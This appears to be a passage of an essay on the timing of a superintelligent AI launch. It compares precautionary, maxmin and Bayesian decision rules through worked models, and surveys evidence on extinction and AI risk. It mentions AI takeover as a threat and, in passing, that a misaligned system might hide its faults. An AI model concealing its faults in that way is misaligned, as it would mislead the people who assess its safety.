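The most problematic requirement is that only the rejected option has unacceptable outcomes. Climate policy meets it fairly well. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares the worst case of cutting emissions, which she calls "Unnecessary Expenditure", with the worst case of not cutting them, "Methane Nightmare", in which survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. Delaying AI, by contrast, doesn't guarantee anyone an acceptable minimum, because its worst case includes a nuclear or biological catastrophe. For someone who is terminally ill, even the ordinary case of delay is death.

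Gardiner's rule is meant for cases in which there are no probabilities to rely on. A planner who applies it therefore can't dismiss the chance of extinction during a short delay as negligible, because that judgment relies on a probability, such as 0.1% a year, or about 0.5% over five years.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic doesn't help a planner choose between delay and acceleration, because informed people take AI takeover, nuclear war and engineered pandemics seriously. Gardiner's rule fits best when a planner cares much more about human survival than about individual lifespans, is considering only a short delay, and has good evidence that the other risks to survival are tiny. Even then, the rule may be redundant. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that wherever Gardiner's conditions hold, treating the possibilities as equally likely and maximizing expected utility leads to the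 same decision. Hansson criticizes this kind of reasoning, arguing that made-up probabilities create an "illusion of control".

### Other ways to restore a direction

If both options could end in catastrophe, defenders of precaution need some further reason to treat them differently. They have offered at least four.

One argument for waiting rests on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good. A planner whose launch went wrong would have killed people, whereas one who waited would only have failed to save them. This moral asymmetry is not part of ambiguity aversion, and it would favor waiting even if everyone knew the odds.

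The distinction between causing harm and allowing it applies best to whoever launches the AI. If a company wants to launch, a government that permits it is only allowing harm, while a government that bans it is keeping a possible cure from the sick. The distinction may therefore give the company a reason to hold back without giving the government a reason to force it to.

Another is to put the burden of proof on the innovator. This normally requires evidence that the activity meets some standard of safety, not certainty that it is safe. Alessandra Arcuri points out an advantage that does not depend on attitudes to ambiguity. The rule gives developers a reason to study their product's dangers, whereas letting them sell it until someone proves it harmful gives them a reason not to. In the timing model, such a rule could raise k, the rate at which research reduces the launch risk.

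Assigning the burden of proof does not settle how strict the safety standard should be, however, and the launch date depends on that standard. Suppose that the risk today is 20% and falls by 10% a year. A limit of 1% allows a launch after about 30 years, and a limit of 0.1% after about 53. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the stricter limit lowers the overall chance of a good outcome from about 96.1% to 94.7%, because the extra 23 years of exposure add more risk than the safer launch removes. A regulator who looks only at the launch risk would overlook the risk added by waiting.

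Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that reversibility can favor waiting even without ambiguity aversion. But inaction can be irreversible too. Chisholm and Clarke give the example of failing to prevent greenhouse gas emissions, which stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

The last is a plausibility threshold. Hopster, writing about precaution and climate uncertainty, notes that all scholars in the field seem to agree that only realistic threats call for precaution. This threshold excludes far-fetched dangers, and it fills a gap in the maxmin rule, which uses a set of possible probabilities but doesn't say what belongs in it. Whether the threshold favors waiting depends on the test for plausibility. If a threat must have a precedent, AI takeover fails and nuclear war passes, which favors launching. If a threat must be capable of killing everyone, some people would exclude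 nuclear war and keep AI takeover, which favors waiting. If serious concern among experts is enough, both threats pass, and the threshold doesn't help the planner choose.

### One step or the whole series

The precautionary principle faces a further difficulty if superintelligence arrives through many small advances instead of a single launch. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises it in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a comment on work by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne about how humanity might survive AI. She takes the principle to rule out policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, and asks which policies a decision-maker should apply it to.

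Each new model may add very little risk and bring large benefits, so a decision-maker who judges one model at a time will probably allow it, and may even have to, while one who judges the whole series may have to stop it. Häggström's warning against applying a risk limit to each release separately concerns the same problem. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle that determines whether to judge each model or the whole series. Because politicians tend to think short-term, she doubts they will choose the approach that leads to a ban.

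Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a point about politics. But they think an ideal use of the principle would require a ban at some stage, for two reasons. First, a far-sighted decision-maker would consider how this year's AI development affects later years, since AI becomes harder to withdraw as it becomes more embedded in the economy. Second, if the risk keeps rising, it must eventually exceed the level the principle allows, even if nobody can say exactly when.

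The reply seems right about a far-sighted planner, but the same reasoning applies to delay, a point neither side discusses. Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, each extra year of waiting, taken alone, stays within that limit, but fifty years carry a risk of nearly 5%. A planner who adds up the risk from AI over decades should do the same for the risk from waiting. The principle would then require a ban at some stage but forbid a long one.

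Ambiguity aversion doesn't address this problem. The timing models avoid it by assuming a single launch and comparing complete plans, as a far-sighted decision-maker would, but a government that reviews one AI model at a time isn't following a complete plan.

### A legal duty of precaution

The strongest claim for the precautionary principle's authority is that states have already accepted it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They stress that most experts who warn of extinction consider the risk too unclear to dismiss, rather than likely. Their argument is therefore one of the few for restricting AI that starts from unknown probabilities instead of high ones.

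They argue that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental law to public health and now covers existential threats in general. They think the alarm among leading AI researchers is enough to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They also cite an international tribunal on the law of the sea, which linked precaution to the duty of due diligence and held that plausible signs of danger are enough to trigger it. The right to life also requires states to protect people from threats, including uncertain ones. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights drew on the precautionary principle in ruling against Romania for failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks or inform the public about them.

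The principle's legal status is less settled than this suggests. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact meaning remains unclear, and they cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general law.

Even if they are right, the duty doesn't set a launch date. It requires states to investigate the danger, regulate, and cooperate, which a state could do before launching in five years or in fifty. The right to life also covers people who are at risk from pandemics and war during a delay. The law does place an obligation on particular actors, whereas ambiguity aversion is only one planner's attitude and gives nobody else a reason to comply. Cappelen and colleagues observe that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China carried on, and a duty to cooperate at least addresses that problem.

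### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Ambiguity aversion gives a clearer answer than the precautionary principle once the planner has chosen a set of probabilities. The main objection is that a rational planner would not be ambiguity averse. A Bayesian planner would instead assign a single probability to each possibility, revise these probabilities as evidence comes in, and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

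Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, defend the Bayesian approach. In an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, the economists behind the maxmin rule. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the analysis. Savage passed for Ellsberg's single bets, since he kept his preference after thinking it over. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think fewer people would pass if they saw what the preference implies for a sequence of decisions.

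Their main example uses Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Yellow wins either way, and the planner must choose red or black as a second winning color. A maxmin planner chooses black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3.

Now suppose the planner knows they will be told whether the ball is yellow before they choose, and they learn that it is not. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. If the planner updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the maxmin rule now selects red. The planner then abandons the original plan, even though they had anticipated this news when making it.

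A planner who does not foresee the switch to red can end up worse off whatever the color of the ball, by paying a small fee for a plan and then abandoning it. One who does foresee it will want to avoid the news, and would give up as much as a third of the prize to do so, because switching to red replaces a known 2/3 chance of winning with a worst case of 1/3.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the planner revise the set to protect the original plan. In this example, the planner would ignore every possibility in which the urn holds fewer than 15 black balls, although no evidence has ruled those out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs would then depend on past spending. Suppose the prize is $10 and yellow wins only if the planner pays $3 in advance. After learning that the ball is not yellow, a planner who had paid would bet on black and one who had not would bet on red,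 although both have the same evidence and face the same choice.

These are serious problems for a planner who delays a launch partly to learn. The maxmin date may still be right for a planner who can commit to it in advance, but a society can rarely commit for decades.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why Ellsberg's choices feel reasonable. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so suspicion is wise. Ellsberg's subjects may have carried this habit over to an urn that nobody had rigged. In the case of AI, a company that profits from a launch has a motive to make it look safe, and a misaligned system might hide its faults, whereas nobody rigs the risk of an asteroid strike. Suspicion could therefore justify extra caution specifically about the launch. But a Bayesian can also account for this suspicion by assigning a higher probability to danger.

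### The case against precise probabilities

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that the Bayesian planner has to invent numbers. They imagine a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The experts disagree about how likely that is, and the best decision depends on whether the probability is 90% or 20%. They argue that it would not be rational to pick 90% and go to war as if that figure were known. Savage's axioms require only that beliefs be consistent, so someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy them.

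They do not claim that ambiguity aversion is perfectly rational either. A government without good probabilities can keep to a default, such as peace, but this excuses a bias toward the status quo. It can instead plan for the worst case, but this violates the sure-thing principle. They think some situations may have no perfectly rational choice, only choices that are more or less rational.

Their objection is a strong one for launch dates, which also change a great deal with the chosen numbers. But it also counts against the maxmin rule, because the planner has to decide where the set of probabilities ends. In the earlier example, raising the highest plausible λ from 0.5% to 2.5% moved the maxmin date from about 14 years away to today. If nobody can justify a single value of λ, it is hard to see how anyone could justify the exact edge of a range. The smooth ambiguity model avoids a sharp edge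 but needs weights, which are just as hard to justify.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with them that the existing literature fails to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. But he proposes that a planner facing ambiguity should look for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity as such.

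*Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats one option as objectively better than another if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If λ can lie anywhere from 0.2% to 3%, with the other figures as before, a 23-year delay is better than a 40-year one for every λ in the range. The planner can therefore rule out very long delays without knowing λ, disliking ambiguity or choosing between the two camps. The ranking of delays shorter than 23 years depends on λ, so the planner needs a further rule only to choose among those.

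*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known. It would not change the date in Binder's model, for the same reason that risk aversion does not.

### What a Bayesian planner would do

A Bayesian planner would start with the best available estimate of each quantity and average over the uncertainty. For the launch risk, r0, the planner can just use the average, because the chance of a good outcome in Binder's model falls in proportion to r0.

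For the background hazard λ, the planner should average the chances of survival rather than the hazards themselves. If λ is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3%, putting the average of 1.6% into Binder's formula gives a delay of 3.7 years, but the correct delay is 4.2 years. The correct delay is longer because a society that survives several years is more likely to face the lower hazard.

The planner would then check how much harm a wrong estimate could do. Suppose the planner estimates a launch risk of 20%, a λ of 0.1% and a k of 10%, which give a delay of about 30 years. The table shows what happens if one of these estimates is wrong and the planner still launches after 30 years.

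| True value | Best delay | Loss in the chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk today is 35% | 36 years | 0.2 percentage points |
| Launch risk today is 5% | 16 years | 0.6 percentage points |
| k is 2% | 72 years | 2.2 percentage points |
| λ is 0.5% | 14 years | 3.4 percentage points |

The errors in the launch risk move the best date by 6 to 14 years but hardly change the chance of a good outcome. With these figures, a planner who can fund only one more study should probably choose one on the background hazard or the speed of safety research, even though most of the argument is about today's launch risk.

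Bayesian planners can still disagree completely about the date if one counts every death in λ and another counts only human extinction. Better evidence cannot settle this, because they disagree about whose survival matters.

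## Which pessimistic assumption decides the date: a worked example

Neither ambiguity aversion nor a Bayesian average gives a launch date until the planner puts numbers into a model. This example starts from a baseline and changes one number at a time to show which pessimistic assumptions matter. In the baseline, the background hazard λ is 0.5% a year, the launch risk today, r0, is 20%, and research reduces that risk at a rate k of 10% a year. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

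In the basic timing model, the risk worth accepting at launch is λ/(λ + k) = 0.005/0.105, or about 4.8%. The best delay is

T* = (1/k) ln[r0(λ + k)/λ] = 10 × ln(4.2) ≈ 14.4 years.

Waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 88.6%.

### One number at a time

The table changes one figure in each row and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Acceptable risk at launch | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome |
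|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 14.4 years | 88.6% |
| λ is 2% | 16.7% | 1.8 years | 80.3% |
| r0 is 50% | 4.8% | 23.5 years | 84.7% |
| k is 5% | 9.1% | 15.8 years | 84.0% |
| k is 1% | 33.3% | none | 80.0% |

A short rule determines whether there is any delay at all. The planner should launch today if r0 is no higher than λ/(λ + k), which is the same as

r0/(1 − r0) ≤ λ/k.

The left side is the odds of failure, which are 1 to 4, or 0.25, when r0 is 20%. The right side is the rate at which danger accumulates divided by the rate at which research removes it. It starts at 0.05, so it has to grow fivefold before an immediate launch is best. That happens if λ rises to 2.5% or if k falls to 2%. Smaller changes are enough if they occur together, with λ a little more than twice as high as the planner thought and k a little less than half as high.

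The effect of a more pessimistic λ or r0 depends on the ratio of the feared value to the original one. Doubling r0 to 40% adds 6.9 years to the delay, and doubling λ to 1% subtracts 6.5. A planner who doubles both waits 14.8 years, almost the same as before. But r0 cannot exceed 100%, so fear of the launch can extend the original delay to 30.4 years at most. A high enough λ can eliminate the delay entirely, unless a launch today is certain to fail.

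### Why slower research can lengthen the delay or end it

Halving k from 10% to 5% lengthens the delay slightly, but cutting it to 1% removes the delay. A launch today has an 80% chance of a good outcome whatever k is. A launch in 15 years has an 88.6% chance if k is 10%, 84.0% if it is 5%, and 76.8% if it is 1%. A lower k means slower research, which always makes a given delay less attractive compared with launching now.

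The best delay is another matter, because the planner can change its length. It can be written as

T* = (1/k) ln(r0/r*),

where r* is the acceptable risk. A lower k makes 1/k larger, since research needs more time to reach any given level of safety. But a lower k also raises r*, since the planner settles for less safety when safety is slow to arrive. The table separates the two effects by showing how long it would take to reach the original target of 4.8%.

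| k | Acceptable risk | Time to reach a 4.8% risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 7.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10% | 4.8% | 14.4 years | 14.4 years |
| 5% | 9.1% | 28.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% | 14.3% | 47.8 years | 11.2 years |
| 2% | 20.0% | 71.8 years | none |
| 1% | 33.3% | 143.5 years | none |

The delay is longest, at just under 16 years, when k is close to 6%. Below that, the planner settles for less safety, which shortens the delay by more than the slower research lengthens it.

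The same reversal appears in the results for people now alive that Bostrom reports. With a launch risk of 80%, his formula gives the longest delay, about 20 years, when research cuts the risk by roughly 2.5% a year. (For a 95% risk and progress of 1% a year, his table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

If a regulator fixes the acceptable risk in advance, greater pessimism about the productivity of safety research always means a longer delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, simulates a limit on the monthly hazard from AI development. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central scenario assumes, keeping to the limit delays development by 12 months. At half that productivity the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52. Under the maxmin rule, enough pessimism leads instead to an immediate launch.

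Some delays reduce the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, slowing development throughout would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous intermediate systems. But a one-year pause at the start would lower it by almost as much, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers afterward pass through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that the danger of each advance does not depend on how fast it happens.

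### All the fears at once

A planner who is unsure of one number is usually unsure of the others too. Suppose each number has its own range, and any value in one range can occur with any value in the others.

The chance of a good outcome is still the chance of surviving until the launch times the chance that the launch succeeds. For any delay, a higher λ lowers the first chance, and a higher r0 or a lower k lowers the second. The worst case is therefore the highest λ, the highest r0 and the lowest k, whether the delay is 5 years or 50. For a launch today, λ and k make no difference, so this combination is still among the worst. The maxmin planner can put these three values into the ordinary formula and use the launch date it gives.

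This is a simple instance of a general theorem from Riedel's *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (2007). Under certain conditions, a maxmin planner choosing when to stop behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with a single worst-case belief. In one of Riedel's examples, a driver is looking for a parking spot near a pier and does not know how often spots are free. The driver should act as if the lowest possible frequency were correct, regardless of the rest of the range. If that frequency is one in a hundred, the driver should start looking 68 places before the pier. If it is one in ten, the driver should start 6 places before.

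So does the launch date. If λ could be as high as 2% and r0 as high as 50%, the planner waits 11.2 years when the lowest possible k is 5%:

T* = (1/0.05) × ln(0.5 × 0.07/0.02) = 20 × ln(1.75) ≈ 11.2 years.

If k could be as low as 1%, the expression inside the logarithm falls to 0.75 and the planner launches today. The next table gives the maxmin delay, in years, for other ranges.

| Highest λ | Highest r0 | Lowest k 10% | Lowest k 5% | Lowest k 2% | Lowest k 1% |
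|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 14.4 | 15.8 | none | none |
| 0.5% | 50% | 23.5 | 34.1 | 45.8 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 20% | 7.9 | 3.6 | none | none |
| 1% | 50% | 17.0 | 22.0 | 20.3 | none |
| 2% | 20% | 1.8 | none | none | none |
| 2% | 50% | 11.0 | 11.2 | none | none |

Every planner in the table follows the same rule and is equally averse to ambiguity, yet their launch dates range from immediate to almost 46 years away. Ambiguity aversion alone is therefore almost no guide to when a planner would launch.

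The choice of range also affects the chance of a good outcome. If the original figures are correct, waiting 11.2 years gives an 88.4% chance, very close to the best possible, while launching at once gives 80%. If the most pessimistic values in the bottom row's ranges are correct, including a k of 1%, launching at once gives 50% and waiting 11.2 years gives 44%. Launching at once therefore gains 6 percentage points in the bad case and loses more than 8 in the original one. That seems a poor trade unless the bad case is fairly plausible, and the maxmin rule takes no account of how plausible it is.

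Gan's regulator faces a similar problem, in which the choice of policy depends on the lowest possible productivity of safety research. The regulator wants to promise both a limit on the monthly hazard and a maximum delay of one year. Both promises must hold at every productivity that can't be ruled out. In Gan's scenario, no policy can keep both if productivity could be less than 57% of the central value. If the regulator can rule out anything below 69%, a year of pure safety research followed by normal development keeps both promises but loses about 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If it can rule out anything below the central value, the loss falls to about 4%. Evidence about the bottom of the range is therefore valuable even if it doesn't change the best estimate.

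### When the years before the launch count

The basic model gives no weight to anything that happens before the launch. If each year of waiting is instead worth one unit and a successful launch is worth V units, as in the model for people now alive, waiting a little longer changes the expected value in proportion to

1 − λV + (λ + k) r V,

where r is the launch risk at that date. This is positive as long as the risk is high, and shrinks as research reduces it. Setting it to zero gives the formula used earlier,

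r* = (λ − 1/V)/(λ + k).

A smaller V lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the delay. With the original figures, a V of 1,000 gives an acceptable risk of 3.8% and a delay of 16.6 years. A V of 250 gives 1% and 30.4 years.

If V is 200 or less, the planner should never launch. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, humanity can expect another 1/0.005 = 200 years without a launch, so even a perfectly safe launch would be no improvement.

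Pessimism about λ lowers this threshold, because a higher λ shortens the future the planner would give up. At a λ of 1% the threshold is 100, and at 2% it is 50. The delays below, in years, assume a k of 10% and an r0 of 20%.

| V | λ is 0.5% | λ is 1% | λ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 14.4 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| 250 | 30.4 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| 200 | never launch | 14.8 | 4.7 |
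| 100 | never launch | never launch | 8.8 |
| 50 | never launch | never launch | never launch |

When V is 200, fear that λ might be 2% instead of 0.5% changes the decision from permanent refusal to a delay of less than five years. This effect is much larger than any in the basic model.

If V also has a range, the worst case is still the same for every launch date, because a lower V never helps. But a low V can overturn the result of the other pessimistic assumptions. With λ = 2%, r0 = 50% and k = 1%, the planner launches today if V is at least 200. If V could be as low as 100, the acceptable risk falls from 50% to 33% and the planner waits 40.5 years. If V could be as low as 50, the planner never launches. A maxmin planner who cannot rule out a disappointing future after a successful launch may therefore refuse ever to launch, even if safety research is sure to succeed.

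V and λ can also be linked. Suppose a launch removes only half of the background hazard and changes nothing else. V is then 1/(λ/2), and the acceptable risk is half of what it was in the basic model. The delay becomes 21.3 years at a λ of 0.5% and 8.8 years at 2%. A planner who fears a high λ still launches earlier, but waits nearly seven years longer than if they expected the launch to remove the whole hazard.

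### Counting only people now alive

With λ at 2.5% a year and V at 1,400 years, the figures Bostrom uses for people now alive, the acceptable risk is about 19% if k is 10%. Lowering V to 60 years reduces it to 6.7%. If the launch risk today is 20%, the best delay is about 3.5 months with the higher V and 11 years with the lower one. If the risk is 50%, the delays are 9.5 and 20.1 years. The threshold for never launching is a V of 40 years, the life expectancy people already have.

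Bostrom gives a delay of 8 months for the case where this calculation gives 3.5, because he treats a 10% fall over a year as a continuous rate of 10.5%. When today's risk is close to the acceptable level, a difference that small can more than double the delay, so a figure in months is not very reliable.

Bostrom also derives a version with a discount rate ρ. In the notation used here, it is

r* = (λ + ρ − 1/V)/(λ + ρ + k),

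where V is now the discounted value of life after the launch. At 3% a year, the acceptable risk drops from 19% to 16% if life after the launch is only longer, and rises to 26% if it is also twice as good. The two effects cancel when life after the launch is about a quarter better than life now. A planner who is unsure about that improvement therefore can't tell in advance whether discounting favors waiting.

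### When failure is worse than extinction

So far a failed launch has counted as zero, the same as extinction by other means. Some failures could be worse, for example if people survived in permanent misery. Suppose that failure is as bad as success is good. In the basic model, with success worth 1 and failure −1, a launch at date T is worth

exp(−λT) × (1 − 2r(T)).

This is the original expression with the launch risk doubled. The acceptable risk is half as large, and research needs an extra ln(2)/k years to reach it, which is 6.9 years at a k of 10%. More generally, if failure is d times as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk is divided by 1 + d. A d of 9 adds 23 years. When each year before the launch also counts, the formula becomes

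r* = (λ − 1/V)/[(λ + k)(1 + d)].

If even a launch that goes to plan would lead to an outcome worse than extinction, V is negative, no level of risk is acceptable, and the planner never launches.

The table compares the two ways of valuing failure. In the last two rows, λ is 2.5% and k is 10%.

| Case | Acceptable risk, failure worth zero | Delay | Acceptable risk, failure as bad as success is good | Delay |
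|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.8% | 14.4 years | 2.4% | 21.3 years |
| λ is 2% | 16.7% | 1.8 years | 8.3% | 8.8 years |
| k is 1% | 33.3% | none | 16.7% | 18.2 years |
| λ 2%, r0 50%, k 5% | 28.6% | 11.2 years | 14.3% | 25.1 years |
| λ 2%, r0 50%, k 1% | 66.7% | none | 33.3% | 40.5 years |
| People now alive, r0 20%, V 1,400 | 19.4% | 0.3 years | 9.7% | 7.2 years |
| People now alive, r0 20%, V 60 | 6.7% | 11.0 years | 3.3% | 17.9 years |

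The largest changes are in the rows where slow research had led to an immediate launch. Someone who is pessimistic about research and also fears a fate worse than death would wait 18 or 40 years instead of launching today.

But the extra delay depends on treating a failed launch as worse than the catastrophes that could happen during the wait. A war could also end in permanent tyranny. If a background catastrophe is worth −1 as well, and S is the chance of reaching the launch date, the total value is

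S(1 − r) − Sr − (1 − S) = 2S(1 − r) − 1.

The date that maximizes S(1 − r) also maximizes this, so the answer is still the original 14.4 years. To justify the longer delay, a planner has to believe that AI is more likely than other dangers to produce something worse than extinction. That is plausible, but it does not follow from pessimism in general.

### When the worst case changes with the date

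Putting every pessimistic value into one formula works because each value pushes the outcome in the same direction whatever the date. Riedel (2009), in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*, found that the worst case is easy to identify for payoffs of this kind but can change as events unfold when payoffs are more complicated. *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2019) reaches a similar result for two uncertain quantities.

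In the timing model, the shortcut can fail if the unknown numbers are linked. Suppose r0 is 50% and only two models of the world are possible. In the fast world, technology moves quickly, so λ is 2% but k is 10%. In the slow world, λ is 0.5% and k is 1%. Such a link is quite plausible because AI tools that help people design weapons might also speed up safety research.

The slow world is worse if the delay is short, because research has achieved so little, while the fast world is worse if the delay is long, because the background hazard has had time to accumulate. The maxmin planner launches after 29.3 years, when both worlds give the same chance of a good outcome, about 54%. A planner certain of the fast world would launch after 11 years, and one certain of the slow world after 40.5.

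If the ranges were independent, with the same extreme values, the planner would launch today. The result differs only because the link rules out a world with both a high λ and a low k. If the link ran the other way, because societies in conflict neglect safety research, the bad values would occur together and the planner should again launch today. The launch date may therefore depend more on whether the pessimistic assumptions can all hold at once than on how pessimistic each one is.

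It isn't even obvious whether r0 and k are independent, because an expert may already have assumed some successful safety research when estimating the launch risk. Gan therefore runs some calculations with the underlying danger fixed and others with it rescaled so that the overall risk at full speed stays at 75% whatever the productivity of research. A planner who lowers k without checking what the expert assumed about research when estimating r0 could count the same pessimism about research twice or undercount it.

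The speed of research may also change over time. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the launch risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. The best delay is 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, because the second stage ends then and progress slows sharply. Within this range, pessimism about the initial risk does not change the date. If the planner does not know when progress will come, the worst case for a short delay is that it comes late, while the worst case for a long delay may be that it comes early and then stalls.

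Linked numbers also cause a problem for a planner who reconsiders along the way. In the example with two worlds, suppose humanity reaches year 20 and the planner still considers both possible. The danger of the first 20 years is over, so it no longer counts against the fast world. The slow world is now the worse of the two for any remaining wait the planner would consider, and its best launch date is year 40.5. The planner therefore postpones the launch by 11 years, even though the original plan allowed for everything that has happened.

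According to Riedel's earlier paper, a maxmin plan stays the same over time only if the set of models includes every combination of one model's early years with another's later years. The two-world example does not meet this condition because it has no model in which a fast world becomes a slow one. Adding the missing combinations would make the plan consistent, but would also bring back the pairing of a high background hazard with slow research, which the planner had reason to rule out.

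## How uncertain the dangers of waiting and of launching are

The launch dates in the worked example depended on the worst values the planner could not rule out, and those values were illustrative. The evidence about the real values is very uneven, with a little coming from fossils and death records and most from people's judgment.

### The background hazard

Natural dangers are the best-understood part of the background hazard, λ. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) limits the yearly extinction rate from these dangers using only how long humanity has survived. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so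 the true rate is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

Survivorship bias is a worry because a species that had died out could not study its own history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this by assuming that humans need some time to become capable of science. If that ability arises by chance, the bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. Under a high extinction rate, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so early, so they would see a short history behind them. The bias is severe only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to arrive, a pattern they find implausible.

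Even the loosest of these limits, about 0.007% a year, is a fourteenth of the 0.1% in Binder's example. If λ is near Binder's figure, nearly all of it must come from human activity.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their method offers no similar guarantee for nuclear or biological war. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had threatened extinction at a rate of 2.8% a year, humanity would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. The nuclear record therefore rules out only rates above 2.8%, by the same standard that limits natural risk to 1 in 87,000 a year. The planner in the worked example launches at once if λ reaches 2.5%, so history alone can't exclude a hazard high enough to justify an immediate launch. Engineered pandemics and the misuse of AI have even shorter records.

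Another approach is to count smaller disasters and extrapolate. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four pandemics in the past century that killed over a million people, including COVID and HIV/AIDS. At that frequency, the chance of another within ten years is 33.5%. The group lists reasons to lower this figure, such as better treatments, and reasons to raise it, such as public reluctance to accept restrictions after COVID.

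The count is reasonable evidence about pandemics of that size, but a million deaths is only about one person in 8,500. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it reached virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves. Nobody knows how quickly the probability falls between a million deaths and eight billion. The review also finds it likely that new technology will make more devastating weapons possible, so past frequencies could understate the danger.

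Evidence about the misuse of AI short of superintelligence goes out of date quickly. *Dark Speculation* describes a 2024 RAND study in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Models have improved so much that the result is a poor guide to the present danger, let alone the danger after ten more years of waiting.

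We have to rely on expert judgment to fill this gap. The most recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions) and the general public conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.2% a year.

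In a tournament that the Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100, or about 0.12% a year. The medians for particular causes were 4% for nuclear war, 1.8% for biological causes and 0.05% for natural disasters.

None of these numbers is a direct estimate of λ for human extinction. Many catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would leave most of the rest alive, so the extinction hazard should be lower, but nobody knows by how much. The totals also include catastrophes caused by AI, and some of those would be failed launches, which the timing models already count in the transition risk.

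Some figures are much higher because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covers a survey in which 272 AI experts gave a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years. An event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so one very expensive cyberattack would be enough even if nobody died.

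### The transition risk

Every estimate of the transition risk is a judgment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports results from one of the largest surveys, in which 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

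A Bayesian planner who found every researcher equally credible would use the mean, which is more than three times the median. A maxmin planner who ignored only the highest and lowest 5% of answers would plan for 70%.

The table compares this survey with other estimates.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
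| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% | not given |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 12% | not given |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | Middle half: 14% to 50% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | not given |
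| The same experts | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | not given |

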